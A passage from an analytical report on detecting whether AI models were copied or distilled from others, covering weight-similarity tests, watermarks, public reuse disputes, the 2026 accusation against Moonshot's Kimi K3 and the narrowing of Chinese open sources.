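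These rates correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 88. If an analyst initially thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the suspect model was a copy, a positive result would raise that to 47 per cent, which would justify further investigation but not a public accusation. The false-alarm rate is also less certain than that of the tests above, because it comes from one collection of models and not from a proof.

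To use Stemma, the developer of a frontier model would have to find harder questions than those in MMLU. The models in the trial had at most 14 billion weights and made many mistakes on MMLU. A frontier model answers most MMLU questions correctly, and many of its remaining errors probably come from faults in the questions, so other strong models would make them too.

A tester with no particular base model in mind can compare the suspect with many candidates. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly picks the candidate whose outputs are closest to the suspect's, and stops when the remaining candidates are about equally distant. In trials with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the resulting list contained both 96 per cent of the time and had 2.1 names on average. The method mainly guarantees that it will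 seldom omit a true ancestor. An accuser needs a guarantee against naming an unrelated model, which the method offers only when the true ancestors are clearly closer to the suspect than the other candidates are.

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 250 short factual prompts to 32 open-weight models and compared the models' 20 most likely next words or word fragments. This requires more access than Stemma does, since most chat services don't show these lists. The score for each prompt is the number of entries on both models' lists divided by the number on either. Models trained on identical data but sharing no weights averaged 0.48, while fine-tuned models and their actual base models averaged 0.39. There were only three pairs of each kind, and correcting for shared vocabulary almost closed the gap. Even so, a high score can't distinguish a copy from a model trained on the same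 data.

Wu and colleagues also tried to find the bases of five models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. The true base ranked first once and second four times. When they removed the true base from the pool, the top result was always another model from the same developer. An outsider investigating a stolen closed model would also lack the true base, and the method would still rank some other model first.

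### After fine-tuning and compression

Most people who reuse a model change it by training it further, removing parts of it (pruning), building a larger model around it, or storing its weights with fewer digits (quantisation). The weight-based tests still work well after most of these changes.

| Change | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 trained on 750 billion more tokens | Zhu and colleagues, weights | Still detected, with a p-value too small for ordinary computer arithmetic |
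| Llama 3.1 pruned from 8 billion weights to 1 billion | Zhang and Goldstein, weights | p = 10⁻⁶'⁹¹⁸ |
| A 1.8-billion-weight Qwen model expanded into a larger one | Zhang and Goldstein, weights | p = 10⁻³⁶¹'⁰⁴⁹ |
| OLMo 1.7 trained on 2,300 billion more tokens | Kuditipudi and colleagues, training order | p below 10⁻⁴, after queries totalling 256 million tokens |
| Weights stored in 4 bits each | Wu and colleagues, likeliest next words | Similarity to the original of 0.82 to 0.85 |

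In the first row, Llama 2's extra training was more than a third as long as its original training. The last result is weaker than it looks because two different models in the same study reached 0.81. Simple methods that compare weights position by position fail more often. One that Tang and colleagues tested found almost no trace of Llama 2 after pruning, while their own method remained stable.

Stemma's results held when the operator of the suspect model changed its instructions or let it consult outside documents. Across 91 versions set up in different ways, it detected 93.5 per cent of related pairs at the same false-alarm rate. All these changes are ordinary, but deliberate concealment weakens some of the tests.

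### Signs of distillation that look like copying

Chatbots sometimes name the wrong company as their maker. DeepSeek's V3 often called itself ChatGPT when it came out in December 2024. A model built from stolen weights might do this, but so could a model trained on ChatGPT's answers. Even a model whose developer had never used ChatGPT could do it, because developers train on text from the web, which has included many ChatGPT conversations since late 2022.

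In *Distillation Quantification for Large Language Models* (January 2025), Lee and colleagues used adversarial prompts to test whether models would contradict themselves about who had made them, and measured how closely the models' answers resembled those of a GPT model. They concluded that most well-known models showed a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions. They also found higher levels in models that had not yet been fine-tuned. This fits accidental exposure through web text at least as well as deliberate distillation, since developers typically use a teacher model's answers during fine-tuning, whereas the earlier stage relies heavily on web text.

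If a model names another developer as its maker, that is even weaker evidence of stolen weights. A thief has more reason than a distiller to keep the model from naming its real maker, so this clue is more likely to expose a careless distiller.

Watermarks provide firmer evidence of distillation. In a common design, the provider's software uses a secret key to mark half the vocabulary at each step and makes the model choose marked words slightly more often. If *g* of the *T* words in a text are marked, the provider calculates

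z = (*g* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

In ordinary text, z is usually between −2 and 2. If 560 words out of 1,000 were marked, z would be 3.8, and a value that high occurs by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 texts. A student model trained on watermarked answers can acquire the same slight preference for marked words. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) reports detecting this preference with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when only 5 per cent of the student's training text was watermarked.

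This result shows that the provider's text was in the student's training data, but not how it got there. The student's developer may have queried the model, bought the answers from someone else or collected them from public websites. The strength of the signal might help show which, because a few web pages would leave a fainter trace than the answers to millions of direct queries.

A watermark of this kind is also evidence against the direct use of stolen weights, because the provider's software adds it as the model generates text and it isn't part of the weights. As Kuditipudi and colleagues point out, the method doesn't work against someone who runs the model independently. So if the watermarks the US claims to have found in Chinese models are of this kind, they suggest distillation more than theft. The exception is a thief who also used the provider's service, or who stole the provider's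 watermarking software and left it switched on.

Similar style is the least reliable sign that two models share weights. Zhang and Goldstein cite research showing that models of different origin give nearly identical answers to many open-ended questions. Zhu and colleagues found that the first LLaMA, which was trained independently of Llama 2, predicts words more like Llama 2 than Code Llama does, even though Meta made Code Llama from Llama 2. An analyst who relied on similarity would have wrongly picked the first LLaMA as the model related to Llama 2.

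### Four disputes over undisclosed reuse

Four public disputes show how these methods compare with the ways in which people actually discover reuse.

| Suspect | Alleged source | Release | Public suspicion | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-V | MiniCPM | Late May 2024 | Early June 2024 | Admitted within days |
| Pangu Pro MoE (Huawei) | Qwen (Alibaba) | 30 June 2025 | 4 July 2025 | Denied on 5 July |
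| Composer 2 (Cursor) | Kimi (Moonshot) | March 2026 | Within days | Admitted within days |
| Miqu | Mistral, and through it Llama 2 | Late January 2024 | Within days | Confirmed on 31 January |

Three students in the United States presented Llama3-V, a model for images and text, as their own work. Users noticed that its code and settings closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-weight model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. (Zhang and Goldstein call the source MiniCPM-o 2.6, but the complaint they cite names version 2.5.) The most telling test used rare ancient Chinese characters. MiniCPM's developers had trained their model to read these characters on unpublished material, and Llama3-V could read them too.

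This is a stronger form of Stemma's principle, because an independent team would have had almost no way to acquire the skill. Ordinary distillation is also an unlikely explanation, since few people would think to ask a teacher model about such characters. Two of the students apologised, said the third had written the code, and withdrew the model.

According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Four days later, an anonymous author using the name HonestAGI accused the company of plagiarism in an analysis posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that HonestAGI found a correlation of 0.927 between certain weights in Huawei's 72-billion-weight model and those in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. HonestAGI also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's code that named the Qwen team.

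Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab said it had followed the usual rules when using other people's open-source code, which would explain the copyright notice. Programmers often reuse published code with the notice attached, and can do so without using the weights.

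The correlation is harder to assess because its weight as evidence depends on how often unrelated models score as high. The analysis had the same title as a paper by Yoon and colleagues, whose method Zhang and Goldstein later tested on LeaFBench. The method found 99.2 per cent of related pairs at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, so the technique behind the accusation had some merit. But Zhang and Goldstein note that LeaFBench doesn't include models enlarged from smaller ones, and the author accused Huawei of enlarging a smaller model.

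The author's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu Pro MoE among 25 further models they compared. They describe its origin as unclear and say their method isn't meant for direct accusations. The dispute therefore remains unresolved, even though both models are public and anyone with the right skills can compare them.

Cursor, an American coding tool, launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it had built the model on someone else's. Identifying the base model took no statistical analysis, because within days a user noticed an internal model name that included "kimi" in data from Cursor's service. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open model and said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final version had gone into that base. Another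 executive called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said that Cursor had used Kimi K2.5 with permission, through a commercial hosting company, so Cursor had failed to credit the model but had not stolen it.

Miqu is the closest of the four to a theft. In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a compressed model with 70 billion weights. Others soon suspected that it came from the French company Mistral, because its answers were so similar to those of Mistral's closed models. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He said Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2 and had finished on 27 September 2023, the day it released its first public model. The public didn't know about this use of Llama 2 for about four months, and learned of it only because of the leak.

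Zhu and colleagues confirmed the link to Llama 2 in February 2025, more than a year after Mensch had admitted it. The p-value was too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent, even though the leaker had posted only a compressed copy. They could run the test because Llama 2 is public, but showing that the file was Mistral's required Mistral's own copy or confirmation from the company. If the leaker had sold the file to a buyer who ran it on a private network instead of posting it, neither Mistral nor anyone else could have tested it.

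## Would a sudden rise in capability give a rival away?

Testing whether one model was derived from another takes access to the model and, if the suspected source is closed, cooperation from the source's owner. But anyone can see how well a released model performs. When a company that has trailed the leaders by most of a year suddenly comes close to catching up, its rivals suspect that it had help.

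The suspicion that a sudden rise in capability came from stolen weights or distillation rests on three premises. The first is that a developer's computing power and past efficiency roughly predict how good its next model will be. The second is that a model far better than predicted needs another explanation. The third is that stolen weights or distillation could be that explanation. The third is easy to accept, although hidden chips or a good idea could explain the same result. The first two depend on quantities that an outsider can only estimate.

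### Predicting a model's performance

A model's test scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the computing that went into training it. An analyst can therefore write the expected score as

*S* = *a* + *b* log₁₀(*C* × *A*)

Here *C* is the number of calculations used in training, and *A* is the developer's efficiency, or how much performance it gets from each calculation. The analyst chooses *a* and *b* to fit earlier models. Because the formula multiplies *C* by *A*, a developer that uses a tenth as many calculations can reach the same score if it is ten times as efficient.

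The usual estimate of *C* is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Both can be hard to find out. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only a small part of them for each token. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3* (2026), inferred from the announcement that it used about 50 billion. After Moonshot published the weights, codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gave the figure as 104 billion, which roughly doubles the estimate of *C* for any given amount of training data.

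The final training run is also only part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, and that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together. The chips that Chinese laboratories use outside China are especially hard to count. In the podcast *Open models recap* (July 2026), Lambert and Brand said that this use had grown massively in the previous six to nine months, but they had no figure for it. They added that Chinese companies serve fewer users than American ones and can therefore devote more of their chips to training. An analyst who assumed that Chinese companies devote the same share to training as American ones would set the prediction too low.

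No outsider can measure *A* directly. Analysts work it out from a model's score and their estimate of *C*, so an error in that estimate causes an error in *A*. Epoch AI considers three ways in which a company with a tenth of its rivals' computing power could make up the difference: inventing better methods, copying its rivals' methods, and training on its rivals' outputs. Inventing and copying help rich companies too. Training on rivals' outputs, known as distillation, helps the poorer company more, and Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it cuts the computing needed severalfold but not tenfold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an American open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it can't have contributed more than that sixfold saving.

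These uncertainties are large enough to hide a theft. Suppose an analyst's estimate of *C* is typically wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, and her estimate of *A* by a factor of 2.5. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the product is a factor of about 3.2, and an error of two standard deviations is a factor of ten, which is as large as the gap in computing power between the leading American companies and many Chinese ones. A Chinese model that matched the frontier would therefore be only two standard deviations above the prediction.

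Errors of that size in the suspicious direction should occur about 2.3 per cent of the time. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open models. Applying this test to all of them should make about seven look suspicious through estimation errors alone.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Instead of estimating chips, an analyst can ask how far a country's models usually trail the frontier and whether a new model breaks that pattern. The gap is usually measured as the time since the frontier first reached the country's present level, which scaling01 calls the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The forward-looking gap is the time the country will need to reach today's frontier, so it has to be forecast.

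According to Epoch AI, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. More recent figures usually compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same comparison because the best open-weight models are Chinese. On 3 December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

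The choice of test can change how far behind a rival appears more than a year of progress does. By yaroslavvb's count, which uses a broad index of public benchmarks, DeepSeek's V4 Pro came out only 2.2 months after a closed model of the same level, the smallest gap on record. On one of AISI's long hacking exercises, however, V4 Pro did worse than an Anthropic model from seven months earlier.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, also ranks V4 Pro lower. According to tomwong001's *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, CAISI's chart of capabilities up to May 2026 gives V4 Pro about 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,250. If the scale works like the Elo ratings in chess, GPT-5.5 would win about 93 per cent of the time.

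Whether the tests are public matters too. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for questions they have seen, even without cheating, so a model may seem to jump ahead by several months when it has only improved on well-known tests. An analyst who suspects theft should therefore wait for results on private tests.

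### DeepSeek's surprise in January 2025

The best-known jump came when DeepSeek released R1. A month earlier, its V3 model was 9.8 months behind by yaroslavvb's measure, the widest gap in that series. *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest gap around the release of R1. The two studies use different benchmarks, but the lag clearly shrank quickly, and share prices fell sharply on the news.

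Some of the surprise came from how little computing and money R1 seemed to have needed. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, against perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. The tenfold difference is uncertain because Epoch AI calls its o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate". Mowshowitz adds that the famous six-million-dollar figure covered only the computing for V3's training, while commentators compared it with American companies' entire budgets.

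Timing also helped DeepSeek. Training models to reason was new and did not yet take much computing power, and several companies reproduced the technique within months of o1's release. DeepSeek offered a free app that showed users the model's reasoning, and it released R1 shortly before its American rivals' next models. Mowshowitz says it was clear within two weeks that the American companies were still ahead.

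Others suspected distillation. Just Security recounts that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Even if he is right, distillation may not explain much of R1's performance, and nobody outside the two companies has been able to measure its contribution.

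R1 can be explained without stolen weights. DeepSeek published both the model and the method, and other developers got similar results from similar methods. Such replication is about the best defence an accused company can offer, because a theft would not have made the method work for anyone else.

### The accusation against Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026, 15 days after the public release of Anthropic's Fable. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027, according to Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*. K3 didn't quite reach that level. It scored 57.1 on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, against 59.9 for Fable and 58.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, codepointer reports.

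On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. He wrote on X that the company had built an internal platform for distilling American models, which switched between access methods to avoid detection. No one in the government is reported to have accused Moonshot of stealing Fable's weights. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese companies that distilled American models. The Treasury also claimed to have evidence from watermarks.

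Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as Chiacu reported for Reuters. If he was right, Moonshot had more computing power than outsiders thought and could have been expected to build a better model even without distillation, which makes distillation a weaker explanation of K3's performance.

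It is also unclear whether K3 was better than expected. Mowshowitz reports that a preliminary score on Epoch AI's capabilities index put it exactly on the Chinese trend line, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who trains open models, estimated a gap of three to five months in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*. Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, put K3's pre-training about eight months behind. These estimates, all made within days of K3's release, differ by more than a factor of two, and only the lowest would make K3 a departure from the earlier trend.

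### Moonshot's explanation

Moonshot AI denied the accusation. In its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the company says that design changes and better training data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, its model of a year earlier. One design change lets later layers draw directly on the results of earlier ones. In Moonshot's experiments, it matched an ordinary model's performance with 20 per cent less computing, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. That is a gain of 1.25 times, so the other design changes and the better data would together have to double efficiency to reach 2.5.

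This is plausible but hard to check. Moonshot published K3's weights and code, but Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that the company kept the training data private and described only how it had collected them. Outsiders can confirm the design and repeat the tests, but they can't retrain K3 without the answers from American models to see how much worse it would be. Epoch AI would also expect a gain of about 2.5-fold from distillation, so outsiders can't tell from the size of the gain whether distillation produced it.

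China's *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, responded to the White House on 25 July with a commentary arguing that distillation could not have given K3 its abilities. It quoted Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, who called K3 an original design built from scratch and not a compressed imitation of another model.

Hsu's point is a good answer to a charge of stolen weights, because weights fit one design and Moonshot had described important parts of K3's design in its own earlier papers. But it doesn't answer the actual charge of distillation, because a developer can train a model of any design on another model's answers. The newspaper also relied heavily on Lambert, whose claim was weaker than its own. He had written that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree", though in the podcast with Brand he said he thought Chinese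 laboratories did use strong models such as Anthropic's Opus for some of their training examples.

### Was two weeks too short?

Outside researchers objected that Moonshot could not have built K3 from Fable in the two weeks between their releases. They were right about most of K3's training. Epoch AI treats three months as typical for a large training run, and K3's training data reportedly end in early 2026.

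Moonshot could have collected the answers quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of running 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks. At that rate, Moonshot could have collected more than 10 million exchanges in 15 days. If each contained 1,000 tokens, the total would have been more than 10 billion. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1.

Using Fable's answers in time would have been harder. Developers normally train on a teacher's answers early in post-training, the stage that turns a predictor of text into a useful assistant. Research notes titled *Kimi K3*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, list the later steps from Moonshot's technical report. Moonshot next trained nine versions of the model by trial and error (reinforcement learning), then distilled them into one. To add Fable's answers at the usual point, Moonshot would have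 had to repeat these later steps in less than two weeks.

But the two-week limit may be wrong. Chiacu reports that the US government had withdrawn Fable about a month before K3's launch, so some people must have had access to it by mid-June. If Moonshot was among them, it had at least a month to use Fable's answers. It could also have trained K3 on answers from earlier Claude models, which would have given K3 many of the same habits. The timing is therefore strong evidence that Moonshot did not owe K3 mainly to Fable, but only weak evidence that it never used Fable or another Claude model.

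Another possibility is that Moonshot used Fable as a judge. The technology writer Ben Thompson argued that distillation matters more in reinforcement learning, because a strong model can grade the student model's attempts. Lambert replied that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, so a grader like Fable would be too slow and "insanely expensive".

Lambert's cost argument is weaker than it sounds. Suppose Fable graded 30 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each and wrote 1,000 tokens about each one. At the price Gordon gives, $50 per million tokens of output, the verdicts would cost $1.5 million. Reading the attempts would add $15 million if input cost $10 per million tokens. The total is less than 1 per cent of the $2 billion that Moonshot raised in May. Lambert's other objections are better. Waiting for Fable would slow down the training, and a grader that Moonshot had built for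 the purpose might do as well.

Researchers don't know how much a stronger teacher model helps. According to Lambert, the best public collection of reasoning examples still comes from an old Chinese model, QwQ-32B, and many people have tried stronger teachers without improving on it. If that holds for Moonshot, Fable's answers may have helped it little more than those of an older model that anyone could download.

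### What the accusations rested on

CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* notes that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that researchers criticised the lack of evidence. Outsiders had some evidence, but it could not establish Kratsios's claim.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What an outsider could check |
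|---|---|---|
| The government's information about Moonshot's platform | US government | Nothing |
| Requests from linked accounts | Anthropic and other providers | Nothing, unless they publish the records |
| Watermarks in text | Whoever holds the secret key | Nothing without the key |
| K3's claims to be Claude | Anyone who can query K3 | How often it makes them |
| K3's weights and technical report | Anyone | Its design and scores, but not its training data |

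One user found that K3 identified itself as Claude about one time in ten. Others thought its written reasoning resembled Claude's, for example in ending with decisions about formatting. Mowshowitz concluded that distillation from Claude was "clearly part of the story" but nowhere near all of it. That is a fair reading, though some of Claude's text may have reached K3 through public websites. These clues also can't show whether Moonshot used Fable or an older Claude, which was the new part of the accusation.

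The size of the effect is even less certain. Gavin Leech, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guessed that 15 per cent of K3's unusually large benchmark gains came from distillation from Claude, and 45 per cent from training aimed at the tests and various kinds of cheating. He gave no method for dividing up the gains, so the figures mainly show that even someone who believed the distillation had happened did not think it was the main cause.

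Anthropic's records are stronger evidence of distillation, but they concern other events. In February, months before Fable's release, it named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, so that disclosure shows at most what Moonshot had done by then. The June disclosure concerned Alibaba. CyberScoop reports 25,000 fraudulent accounts, which works out at about 27 exchanges per account per day, and a busy programmer could easily send that many. Anthropic had to link the accounts to see a campaign, which no outsider could have done.

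The 8 September joint advisory from NSA, CISA and the FBI described the methods of such campaigns in more detail. Providers can search their own logs for those methods, but other readers have to take the agencies' word for who was responsible.

The agencies may well be right, since they can combine several companies' records with secret intelligence. But in that case, officials based the K3 accusation on closed sources and then announced it. K3's performance may have drawn attention to Moonshot, but it did not prove the accusation.

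It is also becoming harder to tell whose outputs a developer used. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers. American companies use them too. Gordon reports that Thinking Machines, a San Francisco start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its Inkling model. If K2.5 had been trained on Claude's outputs, some of Claude's traits could have reached Inkling without Thinking Machines sending Anthropic a request.

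### How large a jump would mean something

If Moonshot had been running stolen weights, Anthropic would have had no suspicious accounts to link. An outside analyst would have had only the model's behaviour as evidence, and only if Moonshot had let the public use the model.

Some features of that behaviour would be more informative than a high score. A stolen model should do as well on private tests as the original, while distilled models often do worse. A State Department cable in April 2026 said that distilled models match the originals on selected benchmarks but not in full. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios doubted whether distilled models' abilities would last.

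A rival's skill at tasks a closed model refuses is another clue to whether the rival distilled that model or stole its weights. Fable turns down many requests about hacking, so a student model trained on its answers could learn little about it. A thief with the weights could train the refusals away and keep the skill. One security tester found K3 worse than xAI's Grok 4.5 on most of his tests, which fits distillation better than theft. The result would also fit if K3's developer had left hacking out of its training data. Another tester, however, placed K3 close to GPT-5.5.

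The illustrative errors from earlier give a rough answer for the size of the jump. Suppose distillation is worth a factor of four and a stolen model has an 80 per cent chance of performing at the frontier's level. The table shows how strongly a rise to that level would favour theft over distillation as the explanation.

| Developer's computing power, compared with the frontier | Chance of reaching the frontier by distillation | Likelihood ratio, theft against distillation |
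|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 21 per cent | About 4 |
| One hundredth | 0.3 per cent | About 300 |

If an analyst initially thought distillation 50 times as likely as theft, a ratio of 4 would still leave distillation about 13 times as likely, while a ratio of 300 would make theft six times as likely. But the second result depends on her estimate of the company's computing power, and one undisclosed data centre in Thailand could invalidate it. The test therefore works badly for companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, which have many chips and good researchers, and better for a small company with neither.

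But a small company can also download K3.1 Pro, which would put it within about three months of the frontier by Raschka's measure, however few chips it had used for training. Analysts would then need to explain only the remaining gap, and further training can close part of that gap in a narrow subject. As open-weight models improve, a stolen model becomes harder to identify by its capability.

The speed of a rise in capability is weaker evidence than its size. A company that matches a new closed model within three months has probably not had time to train a response from scratch, but it may have started before the closed model came out, as Moonshot did with K3. Public excitement is no guide. Mowshowitz lists nine Chinese releases between R1 and K3 that people treated as possible turning points, about one every two months, and thinks none of them fundamentally changed the situation.

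A jump would therefore be worth investigating as a possible theft if a company with about a hundredth of the leaders' computing power released a model that clearly beat everything available for download. The model would also have to match the best closed model on private tests in many subjects within about three months of that model's release. And the company must have had nothing comparable in training beforehand.

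## How do closed sources, silence and deception limit the picture?

Almost all the public evidence on Chinese AI comes from records that someone chose to publish and that foreigners could open. Since 2023, Chinese authorities and companies have closed some of those records to readers abroad. Analysts have to question whether the documents they find are truthful, and they can't assume that a document they don't find never existed.

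### What closed, and when

The largest loss came on 1 April 2023, when the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's main academic database, suspended overseas downloads of theses, conference papers, patents and statistics. China's internet regulator had imposed new requirements on the database the month before, according to the Council on East Asian Libraries' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023). Foreign subscribers lost even the abstracts of patents, according to a chart by the distributor East View, *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023).

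Company databases closed to foreign users at about the same time. In May 2023, Reuters' *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023) reported that Qichacha and TianYanCha no longer opened for users outside China. Qichacha had begun requiring a Chinese phone number that April. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) noted that this made many US government reports hard to verify because they relied on Qichacha's records. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, had founded his Chinese company by 30 May 2023, so a foreigner would already have needed a Chinese phone number to look him up on Qichacha.

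Many Chinese government websites are also hard to reach from abroad, though usually by accident. For *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, Brussee (2026) tried to open all 13,508 official Chinese government sites through connections in 14 countries. More than half were inaccessible, but only about 10 per cent of the sites showed deliberate blocking, so about four in five failures were probably unintentional. Most of these came from slow or fragmented networks.

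Brussee links the deliberate blocking to official worries about open-source intelligence. In 2022 China's cabinet told officials to prevent state secrets from leaking through "data aggregation", which means combining documents that are harmless individually but revealing together, much as CSET does.

*The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, a study by the Berlin research institute MERICS, reports that secrecy has grown fastest in technology policy. The Chinese government published 88 per cent of the cabinet's top-level documents in 2015 and 68 per cent in 2022. The science ministry kept its entire five-year plan for science and innovation secret.

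The PLA's procurement notices from 2023 and 2024 had also gone offline by February 2026, when Probasco and colleagues published their study of them. The PLA may have wanted to hide them from foreigners, but government offices routinely remove old documents. Newer records were still available. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) used Chinese procurement contracts dated up to 15 January 2026, and the House committees described a military notice from July.

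There is little evidence of travel limits on AI researchers. ThreatCluster's *China's AI Talent Exodus Sparks Boycott of US Conference Amid Sanctions Dispute* (2026), a summary of other outlets' news, mentions reports that China barred the founders of the AI company Manus from leaving, but that doesn't establish a general policy. American visa rules also keep researchers apart, and The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) cites a study that found joint Chinese and American work on AI peaked in 2019. When researchers meet less often, there are fewer chances to learn about unpublished work.

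These restrictions have made research slower and more expensive but have not stopped it. Haver read Chinese military patents in 2025, two years after CNKI closed its patent collection to foreigners. Cheung and Reuters were still finding Chinese papers on distillation in 2026.

### The NeurIPS boycott

The next disruption came on 23 March 2026, when the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a prestigious American AI conference, published a handbook that barred papers from institutions under US sanctions. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that the organisers had linked to a search tool that covered more organisations than the law required them to exclude. Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision were among the companies affected, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring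 Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

The China Computer Federation called for a boycott two days later. On 27 March the organisers apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers and replaced the link. The same day, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential national body, nevertheless stopped funding trips to the conference.

CAST's other sanction is narrower than press coverage suggests. In its *Statement* (2026), CAST excludes NeurIPS 2026 papers only as "representative achievements" in applications for projects it funds, and says it still recognises their influence if Chinese societies evaluate them fairly. The Wire China reported more broadly that CAST would not consider the papers an academic achievement when assessing scientists' work. Researchers may have taken the broader view anyway. One who had helped to run earlier conferences told The Wire China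 that many colleagues would not submit papers for fear of harming their careers at home.

The boycott damages a useful data series. In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor. If the Chinese share falls at the 2026 conference, which opens in Sydney on 6 December (NeurIPS, 2026), an analyst could mistake the protest for secrecy or decline. To avoid this, she would have to look for the same authors at other conferences, including the Chinese ones that CAST now prefers to fund.

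### What stays open, and why

Chinese AI companies still disclose a great deal. Most of the country's laboratories publish their models' weights and code, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), which was written for a commission that advises the US Congress. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

The companies have commercial reasons for this openness. Free models attract users, some of whom improve them, and Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software anyway. The government supports open models because it wants to spread AI throughout the economy and depend less on foreign technology.

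Developers sometimes withhold the weights of their largest models. Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen3-Max, which is the largest model on Luong's list of Chinese models from 2025 and used the most training data and computing power. Luong still reports that it has a trillion weights and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. An outsider could use those figures to predict its performance, but could not compare its weights with another model's.

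Academics publish because their careers depend on it. Authors in China led 40 per cent of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery, an American society, published in 2025, double the 2020 figure. Government offices also have reasons to disclose information, such as fighting corruption and telling companies which rules to follow. MERICS therefore expects the record to become more "curated" rather than close completely.

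### The dilemma of publishing

When analysts cite their sources, they also show the owners of those sources what foreigners can read. In May 2023, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that China had begun restricting databases in earnest after reports based on public information alarmed senior officials. Those reports covered the Chinese military's cooperation with private companies, its purchases of computer chips, and a programme for recruiting scientists abroad, according to *China's Data Crackdown, ChatGPT Crime* (Schneider and Zhang, 2023).

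The newspaper named CSET among the think tanks responsible. In *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid on Chinese Data*, CSET confirmed that its access to CNKI had changed that March. The Center for a New American Security, another of the think tanks, argued in *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) that the restrictions made both countries less safe.

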